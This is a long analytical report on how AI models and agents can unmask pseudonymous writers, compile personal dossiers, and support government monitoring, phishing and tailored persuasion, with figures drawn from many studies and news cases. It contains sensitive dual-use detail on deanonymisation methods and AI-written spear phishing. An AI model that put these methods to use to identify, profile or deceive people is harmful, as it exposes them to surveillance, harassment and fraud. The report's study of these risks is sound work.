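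Claude Fable 5.2 correctly identified the reviewer for 55% of the reviews. Claude Opus 5.5, released less than two months earlier, did so for 49%, and the weakest model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, for 5%. The conference publishes a list of its reviewers, which anyone trying to unmask a reviewer would use. When the researchers gave Fable 5.2 that list of 3,672 names, its accuracy on a sample of 2,000 reviews rose from 55% to 76%. The highest possible accuracy was 84%, because some reviewers had opted out of the list.

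This is the most convincing evidence that text alone can expose someone, because the reviewers expected anonymity and the model had no help. But the reviews are long and technical, and a reader knows from the first line that the author is a machine learning researcher, so the search starts with thousands of people instead of 100 million. Slack Water's posts about tides don't narrow the search nearly as much.

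The researchers also tested 1,258 Reddit comments by 860 users, all posted after 22 September 2026. Fable 5.2 named the right account for 31% of them. The result depended heavily on how much the person had posted in the same forum over the previous year:

| Author's activity in the forum | Comments attributed correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 2% |
| 1–50 posts and comments | 13% |
| More than 500 | 69% |

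Fable 5.2's accuracy also varied by forum. It identified who wrote 79% of the comments in a forum about the programming language C++ but only 13% in one about anthropology. Desai and colleagues suggest that AI companies may collect more text from programming forums because it helps train models to write code.

The answers in this test were Reddit usernames, not legal names, and Reddit shows the username next to every comment, so a correct answer exposed nobody. The danger is that a model could recognise the same person's writing on a throwaway account or another site and link it to their main account. The test makes this more plausible but doesn't measure how often it would work, and people may write differently when they are trying to hide their identity.

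### Why the training data matters

A model can recognise the author of a new text because its training data included that person's earlier writing. AI companies don't disclose their training data in enough detail to check this, so the researchers tested it indirectly. They gave the model only a name or username and asked it to rate how familiar the name was, from 0 to 3. Fable 5.2 correctly attributed 76% of the ICML reviews by people it rated 3 and none of those by people it rated 0.

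For Reddit accounts, Opus 5.5's familiarity rating separated the users it could identify from the others with an AUC of 0.89, compared with 0.78 for an outside measure of exposure, the number of posts in the past year. This is still only a correlation, since well-known authors may also write more distinctively or mention more recognisable facts. Exposure is nonetheless the simplest explanation for why the model recognises established writers but not newcomers. Opus 5.5 identified none of 91 stories by authors who were unfamiliar to it.

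Whether a model can identify the person behind an account depends partly on how much reasoning it does. When Fable 5.2 used the most reasoning effort instead of the least, its accuracy rose from 8% to 38% for Reddit accounts that were slightly familiar to it, and from zero to about 8% for unfamiliar ones. Accuracy for very familiar accounts hardly changed, at around 90%. More computation seems to help a model recall information it has only weakly retained, so people it fails to identify with little reasoning may still be identifiable with more.

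Many authors can be identified from the content of their writing. Among 1,559 published reviews from journals in various fields, 106 cited the reviewer's own work. Fable 5.2 correctly named the reviewer for 80% of these and for 17% of the others. In a small test on 34 research papers, Opus 5.5 was given five keywords about each paper and asked to name two people who worked on the subject. One of them was an author of the paper in 12% of cases, which rose to 53% with the title and abstract. When the model was instead given the whole paper and asked who wrote it, it named an author in 76% of cases. Much of its success therefore comes from knowledge of who studies which subjects, and the rest comes from the further detail and style in the full text.

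For Slack Water, "half a page on the lifeboat station's new roof" is a clue to the author's identity, just as a citation to the author's own work can be. Taking care over spelling and punctuation would not hide that clue.

Longer stories were also easier to attribute. Fable 5.2 identified who wrote 14% of stories under 500 words and 43% of those over 4,000. The study included no tweets, which are shorter than any of these stories. But when an account has thousands of tweets, a searcher can use more than one.

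An overall accuracy of 31% understates the risk if the model's confidence indicates which answers are likely to be correct. On the recently published texts, Fable 5.2 reported at least 25% confidence for a quarter of its answers, and 87% of those were correct. Someone trying to identify an author could ignore the other answers. Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 refused fewer than 2% of the requests.

A model can also use this knowledge to forge posts. Opus 5.5 wrote two comments in the style of each of 565 Reddit accounts after seeing only the username and the forum. It then attributed at least one of its own imitations to the person it was imitating for 74 of the 166 accounts that it knew well and had identified from real comments. The researchers did not test whether the imitations would fool people. But if a model can mistake a forgery for someone's writing, its attribution is poor evidence that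 this person wrote a particular post.

Journalists seem especially easy to identify. disassociated's *AI agents might be able to identity anonymous online writers* (2026), a blog post, quotes the American journalist Kelsey Piper, who reported that Claude Opus 4.7 could identify her from unpublished text, including some from her schooldays. The post suggests that people who have published a lot under their own names are most at risk. Slack Water's owner has ten years of bylines. News reports are edited and follow a house style, though, so they may resemble a reporter's writing outside work less closely than Piper's essays resemble hers.

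Experiments like Piper's are easy to get wrong at home, because the software may have access to the user's identity. In an early run, Desai and colleagues saw a coding tool quote the user's email address while attributing a text that the user had written. They designed their main tests to keep such information from the model.

### What an agent can find once it has a name

Paleka, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling*, studied an agent that starts from a person's name rather than a pseudonymous account. According to Antipov (2026), in *Интернет помнит всё, а ИИ знает, где искать. Эпоха цифровой анонимности заканчивается*, a report on the Russian security site SecurityLab, the agent also needs enough detail to rule out others with the same name. It then searches social networks, public registers, websites, photographs and commercial databases, including services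 that search leaked data. The results therefore don't measure what posts alone reveal.

The researchers compared the agent with three professional private investigators, who charged an average of $72 an hour. The agent and the investigators were asked 88 questions about the families, relationships, homes and other personal details of seven consenting volunteers. The investigators could use their usual databases and AI tools. They spent about four hours on each case, at an average cost of $284, and answered 55% of the questions correctly. The agent matched that for $16. With an average budget of $70, it answered 78% correctly, including 15 questions that none of the investigators got right.

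The sample was only seven people, and the investigators could not interview witnesses or visit places, as they would on a normal case. The comparison is evidence that using an agent cuts the price of searching online by a factor of about 18, but not that an agent could replace an investigator who also works in person.

In a larger part of the study, the agent wrote dossiers on about 140 volunteers, 89 of whom read theirs in full and completed an evaluation. A typical dossier had 12,800 words and 12 photographs and cost about $100 to produce. The volunteers rated the accuracy of their dossiers 8.2 out of 10 on average. About 80% found at least one surprising fact, and the median number of surprises was 11. Their median estimate was that such a dossier would take 30 hours of human work.

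Some of the findings were intimate. One dossier gave the dates of two overlapping relationships, and the volunteer confirmed an affair that he or she had "thought was well hidden". Another gave a home address the agent worked out from a family's email domain, which abbreviated the street name and house number. A third named the father of someone who said that neither of them had ever mentioned the connection publicly. Some discoveries drew on information from relatives and acquaintances, so a person's own silence did not always protect them. Antipov reports that the agent also linked volunteers to anonymous accounts, searching from a known person to an anonymous account as in the LinkedIn to Hacker News search.

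Twenty-seven percent of the volunteers thought the information could do serious harm. The study had ethics approval, and the researchers have not released the agent because it could be misused, according to 爱范儿's *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026), a Chinese technology report.

Nearly all the volunteers (97%) also found at least one error in their dossiers, which were long and made many claims. When the researchers examined the dossiers of 20 volunteers in detail, only about 3% of the claims were false, and another 2% could not be settled. At that rate, a dossier with 300 claims would contain about nine false ones. In one case the agent mistook a pet cat's Facebook page for the profile of the volunteer's sister. In another it cast unfounded doubt on a volunteer's professional achievements, which could do real damage if an employer read it.

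The volunteers could spot these errors because they knew their own lives. A stranger reading the same dossier would have no such advantage.

The risk is greater when someone combines the two kinds of search, using an agent to name a pseudonymous account's owner and then requesting a dossier on that name. About 3% of the dossier's claims may be false even if the name is right. A wrong name may produce a dossier that is just as accurate, but about a person who never wrote the posts. Even at the 90% precision of the Hacker News test, one named account in ten would lead to a dossier on the wrong person. For Slack Water, the person most likely to be misidentified would be another reporter at the same newspaper, whose town, job and employer would all appear to confirm the match.

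## How do governments sort and monitor people by what they post?

In the cases made public since 2018, officials mostly sorted and monitored people by hand. They tried to buy a database of journalists, told visa staff to check LinkedIn profiles for certain jobs, and ordered platforms to name the owners of accounts that criticised the government. One planned system relied on face recognition, but there is no evidence that any of these governments used an automatic role classifier.

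Most of the detail about how governments monitor people's posts comes from the United States, because its courts publish filings and its agencies advertise contracts. Other governments may do more of this monitoring but disclose less about it.

### Databases of journalists

On 3 April 2018, the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) advertised for a contractor to provide "Media Monitoring Services". In a records request, the privacy group EPIC (2018) described the job as monitoring news sources around the world and compiling a database of journalists and "media influencers". The notice, as quoted by the fact-checking site Snopes, covered social media as well as traditional news.

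This plan was broader than the department's 2015 notice on monitoring during emergencies because it called for a searchable list of people before any emergency had happened.

The DHS press secretary called critics conspiracy theorists and said the plan was "nothing more than the standard practice of monitoring current events in the media", according to TheBlaze (2018). That comparison has some merit, since press offices have long kept lists of journalists sorted by subject, but a security agency can do more with such a list. EPIC asked for the privacy assessment that it said the law required. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights organisation, also requested records, according to Georgetown Free Speech Project's *DHS seeks to compile, and subsequently to monitor, a list of journalists* (2018). The notice shows what the department wanted to buy, but not that anyone built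 the database or used software to decide who belonged in it.

Reuters' *Chinese province targets journalists, foreign students with planned new surveillance system* (2021) describes a tender of nearly 200 pages from the police in Henan, a province of 99 million people. The police wanted 3,000 face-recognition cameras, linked to national and regional databases, to compile files on journalists, international students and other "suspicious people". The system would sort journalists into red, yellow and green, in decreasing order of risk. It would alert police when a journalist checked into a hotel, bought a ticket or crossed the provincial border, and officers would respond according to the journalist's colour.

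The province awarded the contract, worth 5 million yuan ($782,000), to the technology company Neusoft in September 2021 and gave it two months to finish. Reuters could not establish whether the system was operating. The tender gave no reason for tracking journalists, but an earlier summary of the project said it would help "protect national sovereignty, security, and interests".

Reuters doesn't report how police would choose a colour, and doesn't mention anyone reading posts. Police would need to identify journalists before the system could track them. China issues press cards to journalists, including foreign correspondents, so police probably have a list already. Inferring roles from posts is more useful to a government that lacks such records, or that wants to find people who report without a press card.

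### Tracking 923 journalists on Twitter

Jarwar (2019), in *A Framework for Detecting Event related Sentiments of a Community*, showed how one researcher could compile a list of journalists from public information and then monitor them. In this dissertation, written at Quaid-i-Azam University in Islamabad, he measured how Pakistani journalists felt about news events. He chose journalists because they influence public opinion and mostly keep their tweets public.

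He began with three well-known journalists and collected 7,477 public Twitter lists that included at least one of them. The lists had 2,257 different titles. He manually picked out 166 that indicated journalists, such as "Pak Journalists" and "Sahafi", the Urdu word for journalist in Roman letters. This left 592 lists, which led to 15,390 more accounts. He filtered these by location and description, partly by hand, and ended up with 923 Pakistani journalists.

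The role came mainly from the titles other users had given their lists, as in Sharma and colleagues' earlier method, and not from the journalists' tweets, so this isn't content-only profiling. A journalist with a blank profile description could still have been on dozens of lists, though the last filter might have missed the account.

Over six days in January 2015, Jarwar downloaded 2.1 million of the journalists' tweets. He used keywords to find the tweets about three events of 2014, then used two programs to score how positive or negative they were. The table shows the results from Stanford CoreNLP, which he considered more accurate.

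| Event | Tweets | Accounts that took part | Tweets scored negative or very negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army operation against militants in North Waziristan | 11,007 | 605 (66%) | 76% |
| Anti-government marches on Islamabad | 144,845 | 796 (86%) | 70% |
| Men's hockey Champions Trophy | 13,222 | 597 (65%) | 65% |

The hockey figure is a reason to doubt the other two. Pakistan beat India in the semi-final and came second in the tournament, yet the software classified about two-thirds of the tweets as negative. It probably scores short, informal tweets, some of them partly in Urdu, too negatively. If so, the 76% for the army operation is weak evidence that journalists opposed it. Even accurate scores would not show whether they did, because a tweet mourning soldiers killed in the operation is negative without being critical of the army.

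The list of journalists had errors too. Jarwar examined 90 tweets, 30 for each event, and noticed that ten came from accounts that seemed to belong to news agencies, blogs or politicians. Twitter users often put all of these kinds of accounts on the same list.

The dissertation presents its method as useful to governments, opposition parties, news agencies and marketers. It suggests that the results could also show which members of a community felt positive or negative about an event. It names the two accounts that tweeted most about the army operation and reproduces their locations and descriptions, which show that both had ties to Waziristan. Nothing suggests that a government used this work. But a government could use the same method to list reporters who disapproved of a military campaign, and the list would include some reporters whose tweets the software had misread.

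### Visa applicants with the wrong job

The clearest case of a government sorting people by role concerns US visas. On 2 December 2025, the State Department sent its missions a cable about applicants for H-1B visas, which admit skilled workers. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, which records changes in US immigration policy, the cable told officers to check the résumés or LinkedIn profiles of applicants and their family members for work in areas including fact-checking, content moderation, online safety, compliance, and misinformation or disinformation. Michigan Public (2025) reports that officers also had to check media articles that mentioned the applicant, and that the order covered both new and returning applicants.

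Consular officers do this reading, and there is no evidence that software assigns the roles. A pseudonym gives an applicant little protection. If the owner of the Slack Water account had once worked on a fact-checking desk and applied for one of these visas, the officer could find the job on a résumé without seeing the account.

The government's stated aim is to deny visas to people who have censored Americans. The cable singled out H-1B applicants because many have worked in technology, including for social media or financial companies that the government accused of suppressing protected expression. More generally, the State Department said it had to make sure that visa applicants did not intend to harm Americans or national interests.

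An officer who follows this instruction has to infer a person's job from their profile, then infer from the job whether they took part in censorship. The first inference is usually easy, but a job title is poor evidence for the second. Many compliance officers work on money-laundering rules, and many content moderators remove fraud and child abuse material. Better software for labelling roles would improve only the first inference.

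In March 2026, a group of researchers sued over the wider policy of denying or revoking visas, or deporting people, because of such work. PolitiFact reported that the government had sanctioned five people by the time of a hearing in May. The researchers' lawyers denied that the five had worked for foreign governments and said the administration was punishing a viewpoint. It is not known how many ordinary applicants have lost visas because an officer read their LinkedIn profiles.

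The court suspended the policy on 14 July. It found that the policy probably violates the First Amendment, according to *Federal Court Suspends Trump Immigration Policy Targeting Technology Researchers* (2026) by the Knight First Amendment Institute, one of the two organisations representing the researchers. The suspension lasts only while the case continues, and the two sides have since argued about how much it covers. On 4 November, the court ruled that it also covers a disputed paragraph, as the filings listed in the institute's *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio* show.

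### Demands for the names behind critical accounts

The US government has also demanded the names of social media users who criticise Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the DHS agency that arrests and deports immigrants. It chose these users for their posts rather than their roles.

At first, DHS mainly used administrative subpoenas, which are demands for records that an agency can issue without a judge's approval. In February, Frenkel and Isaac (2026) reported in the *New York Times* that Google, Reddit, Discord and Meta had received hundreds of them in recent months, according to four anonymous government officials and technology workers. DHS wanted names, email addresses, telephone numbers and other details for accounts that had criticised ICE or shown where its agents were. Google, Meta and Reddit complied with some of the demands.

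In one case, DHS subpoenaed Meta on 11 September 2025 for the identity of the owner of Montco Community Watch, a pair of Facebook and Instagram accounts that posted warnings of ICE activity to about 10,000 followers in Pennsylvania. Meta told the owner on 3 October that it would hand over the information unless it received a copy of a court challenge within ten days. The owner contacted the ACLU, which filed a challenge. At a hearing on 14 January 2026, a government lawyer argued that DHS could investigate threats to its officers and obstacles to their work. DHS withdrew the subpoena two days later.

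The lawsuit described in *Feds trying to unmask ICE critics with grand jury* (Robinson, 2026) alleges at least six other withdrawals like this one between early 2025 and early 2026. These withdrawals protected the users who objected but left no court ruling to prevent further demands. People who missed the deadline or could not find a lawyer were not protected, and nobody outside the companies and the government knows how many there were.

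Some demands followed messages that were not public posts. According to the ACLU of Pennsylvania, a man emailed a government official with a concern, and Google soon told him that someone had subpoenaed his personal information. Federal agents knocked on his door a few weeks later. DHS also demanded a Canadian's personal and location data from Google after he posted criticism of federal agents' killing of two people in Minneapolis. He has sued to block the demand, according to the ACLU of the District of Columbia.

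### From agency subpoenas to grand juries

Prosecutors then began to use grand juries, panels of citizens that hear evidence in secret and decide whether to bring criminal charges. Prosecutors usually issue grand jury subpoenas themselves, without a request from the jurors or a judge's review.

The Civil Liberties Defense Center's *CLDC Responds to Federal Court Decision* (2026), a statement by a Reddit user's lawyers, says that ICE first demanded the user's details under a law about imports, exports and tariffs. The government withdrew the demand after the lawyers challenged it, but the next day a grand jury subpoena asked for the same information and more. The Intercept (2026) reported in April that ICE agents had spent more than a month trying to identify the user. In June, Chief Judge James Boasberg refused to block the subpoena.

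Such refusals are normal. In Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Wants to Know Who on Reddit, X Criticizes ICE's Tactics*, a former federal prosecutor said she knew of one attempt to block a grand jury subpoena in her 37 years in the job, and that it failed. The article also mentions an X user whose lawyer says the government pursued him over a sarcastic remark about donating to an ICE officer who had shot someone.

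The broadest challenge so far is a class action that four users filed on 16 November 2026. The ACLU has identified 35 subpoenas from one inquiry, called Investigation 18, and suspects there are many more, according to its *Lawsuit Alleges Sprawling Federal Grand Jury Investigation into Anonymous ICE Critics Online* (2026). The users want the court to halt the inquiry, which they say is meant to gather intelligence on critics and retaliate against them. The government has until 14 December to reply, and Judge Boasberg will hear arguments on 6 January 2027, according to ABC News' *ACLU seeks court order blocking Trump administration's efforts to unmask ICE critics* (2026).

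ICE denies trying to suppress speech and told Newsweek that it investigates "all credible threats" to its employees, officers and their families. Some of the posts do use violent language. One user responded to news of a shooting with "Burn ICE to the ground" and said the same of DHS. In *The Trump Administration Is Using Subpoenas to Identify Online ICE Critics*, a newsletter article summarising the complaint, Sellers (2026) says that a retired prosecutor wrote about killing ICE while comparing the feeling to a child's anger at annoying siblings. An investigator could reasonably want to know more before dismissing such a post.

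That explanation fits the fourth plaintiff, a college student, less well. Sellers reports that the student posts mostly about soccer, with the occasional political insult. According to the filings, the account has no posts from the date given in the subpoena. The student may have deleted a post, or someone may have recorded the wrong date or account.

The public does not know how the government found these accounts. ICE told Newsweek that it uses "various forms of technology", which could mean anything from a keyword search to a language model. Staff could also have found the posts by reading replies to news stories or following up complaints. A keyword search would probably flag "burn" and "kill" near the agency's name, whether the post was a threat or a figure of speech. But the posts described in the lawsuit would also stand out to a person scrolling through replies, so they are weak evidence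 of which method the government used.

### Why use a subpoena if software can guess the name?

A platform's records are usually better evidence of who runs an account than an inference from its posts. According to Sellers, one of the subpoenas asked for the user's name, address, telephone number, device identifiers, internet addresses and billing details. Billing details usually identify a real person, even if the user signed up with a throwaway email address.

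An investigator could instead give the 35 accounts to an AI agent like the one Lermen and colleagues tested on Hacker News users. At the rates in that test, the agent would name about 23 owners correctly and two or three wrongly, for no more than $140. It would probably do worse on people who are trying to hide. The investigator also would not know which names were wrong, and might next visit the home of someone the agent had named.

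But a subpoena has safeguards that inference lacks. The company can review the demand and refuse it, and some companies have given users 10 to 14 days to challenge it in court. Google says it notifies users unless a legal order or exceptional circumstances prevent it. An agent that reads public posts doesn't need the company's help, so the account's owner would receive no notice and have no legal demand to challenge.

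If the court blocks the subpoenas in January, investigators could have more reason to infer users' identities from their posts. There is no evidence that DHS has tried this. The Reddit user's case suggests that any such attempt had not produced a reliable name, since ICE was still trying to identify the user after more than a month and then asked for the platform's records.

It is also unclear what the government does with the names. The ACLU's lawyers say there have been repeated suggestions that officials are building a database of dissenters. Frenkel and Isaac reported that Tom Homan, the White House official in charge of border policy, said on television in January 2026 that he wanted to "create a database". He was talking about people arrested for interfering with, impeding or assaulting officers, a much narrower group than people who criticise ICE online.

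### Have people stopped posting?

People may post less when they think a government is watching, which lawyers call chilled speech. Both US lawsuits allege that this is happening. The Knight First Amendment Institute says some technology researchers have cut back their work, withdrawn from public debate or reconsidered whether they can stay in the country. The ACLU says the subpoenas frighten its clients and others who fear the government will target them for their political views.

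These claims are plausible, particularly for researchers who could be deported, but the organisations making them are trying to win a case and give no figures. The July ruling on the visa policy supports their legal argument but does not show how many people went quiet.

As a counterexample, the Montco Community Watch accounts were still posting almost every day in February 2026, after the dispute over their subpoena. Their owner had free legal help and had just seen DHS back down, so this case may not be typical. Someone who deleted their account as soon as the platform notified them of a subpoena would be much less likely to appear in a lawsuit or news report.

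A better test would measure how often people posted about ICE before and after receiving a notice, and compare them with similar people who received none. Secrecy makes this difficult, because outsiders rarely know who received a notice. Researchers could instead check whether pseudonymous accounts posted less about ICE than accounts under real names after 27 November 2026, when the court papers on Investigation 18 became public. They would need to have saved the posts beforehand, because the count would otherwise miss deleted ones.

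## Do inferred profiles make phishing, harassment and persuasion more effective?

Phishing emails that contain researched details about the recipient get more clicks than generic ones. Researchers disagree about whether tailoring also makes political and charitable messages more persuasive. There is little evidence that profiling software contributes to harassment. A role label on its own probably adds little to most attacks, because reporters and officials are usually easy to look up.

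### Three uses of a profile

An attacker can use a profile to choose whom to approach, to write the message and to find out where to send it.

Role labels are most useful for finding targets who aren't on any existing list, such as people who report on a protest movement without an employer, or the few influential accounts among thousands. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) describes an early system by Seymour and Tully that grouped social media users to find valuable targets who seemed likely to fall for phishing. The system then wrote messages about topics from their timelines, and between 30% and 66% of recipients clicked. Because the system both chose the targets and wrote the messages, these figures don't show how much either step contributed.

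A sender can use a label to choose a topic for the message. Slack Water's owner would probably take more interest in an email about a council report than in one about a research seminar. Anyone who has read the account's posts could choose that topic without a classifier, but a classifier could help a sender choose topics for thousands of accounts.

An attacker who has only a label for a pseudonymous account can reply to it, or message it directly if the owner allows that, but needs a name or an employer to reach the owner's work inbox. The label can help the attacker find a name, but that is a separate and less reliable step.

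### Phishing experiments

Phishing is sending a deceptive message to get someone to click a harmful link or give away a password, and spear phishing tailors the message to the recipient. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) tested spear phishing on 101 people, recruited mainly through universities, who had agreed to receive targeted marketing emails. Participants gave their affiliation and field of work, and an AI tool then searched the web for more information about them. The tool found accurate and useful information for 88% of participants and produced inaccurate profiles for 4%.

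The researchers sent each of four groups of participants a different type of email. Only 12% of the control group clicked the link in an ordinary spam email. The rate was 54% for an email written by human experts, 54% for emails written entirely by AI, and 56% for AI emails that a person could revise.

The control email was a piece of spam that the researchers had toned down until mail filters accepted it. It differed from the other emails in much more than personal detail, so the jump from 12% to 54% does not measure the effect of tailoring. The experts' email is a better comparison. The experts wrote a single offer of joint research and sent it to their whole group, changing little except the name. It did as well as AI emails based on each person's own interests and projects. Apparently it was enough to know that the recipients were students or researchers, which is close to what a role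 label provides. But each group had only about 25 people, so any of the three high figures could be off by nearly 20 points by chance.

In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger experiment on 7,741 employees of TU Braunschweig, a German university, as part of its phishing training. They searched the web for the employees' email addresses and found information about 4,010 people. Small language models summarised the results, picked a fictitious sender and wrote a tailored email, for about three cents per person. Other employees received a generic email, either a survey invitation written by GPT-4o or a fake password notice written by a person.

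The researchers report that tailoring almost tripled the click rate, from 3.9% to 10.0%. However, most recipients of generic emails were employees the search had found nothing about, and they may differ from the others in ways that affect clicking. For example, some of their email accounts may have been inactive. A fairer comparison is with the 600 randomly chosen people who had information online but also received generic emails. The table shows the percentage of delivered emails that recipients clicked, calculated from the paper's counts.

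| Amount of information found | Tailored AI email | Generic email |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 12.7 | 5.5 |
| Medium | 12.1 | 6.6 |
| High | 6.3 | 5.5 |
| All three groups | 10.4 | 5.9 |

In this comparison, tailoring raised clicks by a factor of about 1.8. Some of that increase may come from the subject of the emails, since many of the tailored ones were conference invitations or offers of collaboration. The experiment had no group of academics who all received the same conference invitation, so it did not measure how much the role alone contributes.

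The people with the most information online clicked on tailored emails only slightly more often than on generic ones. Czybik and colleagues suggest that the models paraphrased long profiles too freely and lost the convincing details. That may be part of the reason, but the emails to this group reused only slightly less of the profile's wording than emails to the others did (17% of its words against 18%). Prominent academics may also receive so many unsolicited invitations that they ignore them. If reporters with long public records behave the same way, tailoring would work worst on some of the people attackers most want to reach.

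The click rates are much lower than in the 2024 study, probably because the university had warned its staff a week earlier. BIFOLD's *AI Goes Phishing*, a statement by the Berlin institute where some of the researchers work, argues that the warning, the staff's earlier training and the simple models all make the result an underestimate. This is convincing for the number of clicks but less so for the effect of tailoring, because a warning could reduce clicks on both tailored and untailored emails.

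Better writing could raise the click rate considerably. One of the researchers looked up and wrote to 100 employees, spending seven minutes on each, and 24 of the 99 who received the email clicked. Current models are far stronger than the ones in this experiment and may well write as persuasively as that researcher did.

### Which details make the difference?

Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Engineered Persuasion*, tested how workplace details affect the credibility of phishing emails. They asked 180 US workers to judge emails that GPT-4o had written with increasing amounts of information:

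1. the recipient's workplace
2. the recipient's name and job title as well
3. the recipient's responsibilities as well
4. a coworker's name and a shared project as well

With each step up in level, convincingness rose by an average of 2.4 points out of 100 and the odds that participants said they would click rose by 28%, which would roughly double the odds over three steps. In a later, exploratory analysis, emails from a named person who mentioned the participant's coworker seemed more convincing than emails from a department or organisation, and more participants said they would click.

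The averages don't show how much a job title contributed by itself, and every email that could use one could also use the recipient's name. Participants knew that every email was fake, and they only reported what they would do. They had supplied their own job details, so the model started with correct information. Even so, they became suspicious when an email included something wrong or vague, or used a channel their workplace would not use for that purpose. Profiles inferred from posts contain more errors, so emails based on them would probably contain more of these mistakes.

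Posts can reveal relationships and recent events that a label leaves out. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh, 2026) used a language model to write emails from the captions and pictures of 200 public Instagram accounts, so it went beyond content-only profiling. Ten to fifteen posts per person supplied most of the useful information. A typical email used one or two true details, such as a hobby or a recent trip, and the model invented the rest. In a user study, people found these emails less suspicious than real phishing messages. The researchers did not send the emails to the account owners, so the study did not measure click rates.

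They also cite older work in which adding information about the target's social network raised the phishing success rate from 16% to 72%. Unlike a correct guess about the recipient's job, a colleague's name gives the recipient a reason to trust the sender.

Real attackers select people by role. John Moolenaar, chairman of the US House Select Committee on China, said that the Chinese government often sends harmless-looking inquiries to congressional staff to obtain sensitive information about defence, supply chains and economic strategy (*Moolenaar*, 2026). He was responding to a report of a Chinese espionage effort against the committee's staff. Spies could find many of these people in staff directories, so the case is evidence that a role can make someone a target, but not that anyone used software to infer that role.

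### Does tailoring make a message more persuasive?

A campaigner wants to change what someone believes or does, which is a bigger goal than the one click a phisher needs. Salvi and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4, when given its opponent's demographic details, had 81.2% higher odds of persuading them than a human debater did. If the human had an even chance of success, GPT-4's chance would be about 64%.

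The 81.2% comes from comparing GPT-4, which had information about its opponents, with human debaters who did not. It does not show how much GPT-4 gained from that information, because the comparison also includes any difference between AI and human debaters. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) nevertheless presents the figure as the effect of personalisation and describes a consensus about personalisation's "decisive role".

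Researchers disagree about whether tailoring a message makes it more persuasive. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) contrasts a result in favour of tailoring with large studies in which it added little to a strong generic message. Work by Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) also supports the view that tailoring adds little. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found that only one of the studies it reviewed had explicitly used personalisation.

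These results may differ because the studies made different comparisons. A tailored AI argument may be much more persuasive than an ordinary person's argument, but barely more persuasive than the best general argument the same AI can write. Good evidence for a policy will probably persuade both nurses and teachers, so tailoring the argument to each group would add little.

Whether a message appears more persuasive also depends on which outcome researchers measure. *Sensed but Not Told* describes experiments in which changing a chatbot's emotional language or apparent personality altered people's trust and empathy but had no consistent effect on whether they donated to charity.

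Tailoring can also backfire when the sender is wrong about the recipient. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) reports two studies of donation appeals. In both, appeals tailored to the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones. Personalised appeals raised more money than generic ones only in the second study, probably because its writers addressed their own demographic group, while those in the first had to write for several.

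This means that the precision of a label affects whether it is worth using. Let *p* be the label's precision, *g* the gain from a message tailored to the right role and *l* the loss from one tailored to the wrong role. The average benefit over a generic message is:

benefit = *pg* − (1 − *p*)*l*

Tailoring does better than a generic message only if *p* is greater than *l*/(*g* + *l*). If gain and loss are equal, more than half of the labels must be correct. In the earlier example with 1,000 reporters among a million accounts, only about 12% of the reporter labels were correct, so with equal gain and loss, a campaign aimed at "reporters" would do better with a generic message unless someone checked the list first.

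Much of this research, including *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, used details that participants gave in a questionnaire. Attributes inferred from posts would include more mistakes. University of Zurich researchers used inferred attributes in an experiment on Reddit users who didn't know they were taking part.

Even accurate tailoring can annoy people. *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (2026), which is about replies that challenge harmful posts, cites a field experiment in which AI replies adapted to the context sometimes increased toxicity, while generic warnings reduced later hateful posts.

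The experiments mostly tailored messages to demographics, values or personality, so they are only indirect evidence about role labels. A person's job is a weak guide to their views on taxes or immigration, but a better one to the subjects they follow and the sources they use. A role label would therefore probably help more with getting a reporter to open a message than with changing the reporter's mind.

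### The GoLaxy documents

GoLaxy, a Beijing company that analyses public opinion, appears to have planned to combine large-scale profiling with tailored propaganda. The Record's *The GoLaxy papers* reports that Brett Goldstein, a researcher at Vanderbilt University, received a link to 399 pages of GoLaxy's internal documents in April 2025. An employee unhappy about pay and working conditions seems to have leaked them, according to The New York Times' *China Turns to A.I. in Information Warfare* (2025). Most of the documents are undated, and the rest come mainly from 2020, 2022 and 2023.

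In one document, GoLaxy claims to have profiles of 117 current and former members of the US Congress. The files list only Republican members, although the Times thought the company had probably also collected information on Democrats. The files also mention more than 2,000 American political and public figures and 4,000 right-wing influencers and Trump supporters, as well as journalists, scholars and entrepreneurs.

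The Taiwanese research group Doublethink Lab read the files somewhat differently. According to The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026), its findings include a dashboard covering 5,000 US journalists, more than 4,000 political figures and all members of the 117th Congress. That Congress sat from January 2021 to January 2023, which fits the dates of the files, so "117 members" and "117th Congress" may be two translations of the same phrase.

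GoLaxy claimed to have filtered 180,000 Twitter users in Hong Kong to find about 3,000 key actors and more than 100 opinion leaders, around the time that China imposed a national security law on the territory in 2020. If this is true, the software reduced the list by about 98%. Role labels could be valuable for this kind of selection, which is harder than identifying members of Congress, but the claim doesn't include an error rate.

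The company's plans for Taiwan relied on much more than posts. Its database held about 23 million household registration records from closed sources. One project would have sorted people named in news articles by political attitude rather than job, as "hardliner", "friendly", "swing" or "objective". The resulting lists, with at least 1,000 key people in each group, were meant for use in divisive campaigns.

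The documents don't show how detailed the profiles of US politicians were or what GoLaxy did with them. Former US officials told the Times they had seen no evidence of GoLaxy influence operations in the United States. It is unclear whether the company ever used its system to write and distribute tailored propaganda automatically.

GoLaxy called the Times' information "misinformation". It denied building a bot network or doing any work related to Hong Kong or elections, and said its products mainly used open-source data and did not specially target US officials. It also said it was an independent business with no government affiliation. That last claim is hard to believe because the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state institution, founded the company, and GoLaxy began removing references to its national security work from its website after the Times contacted it.

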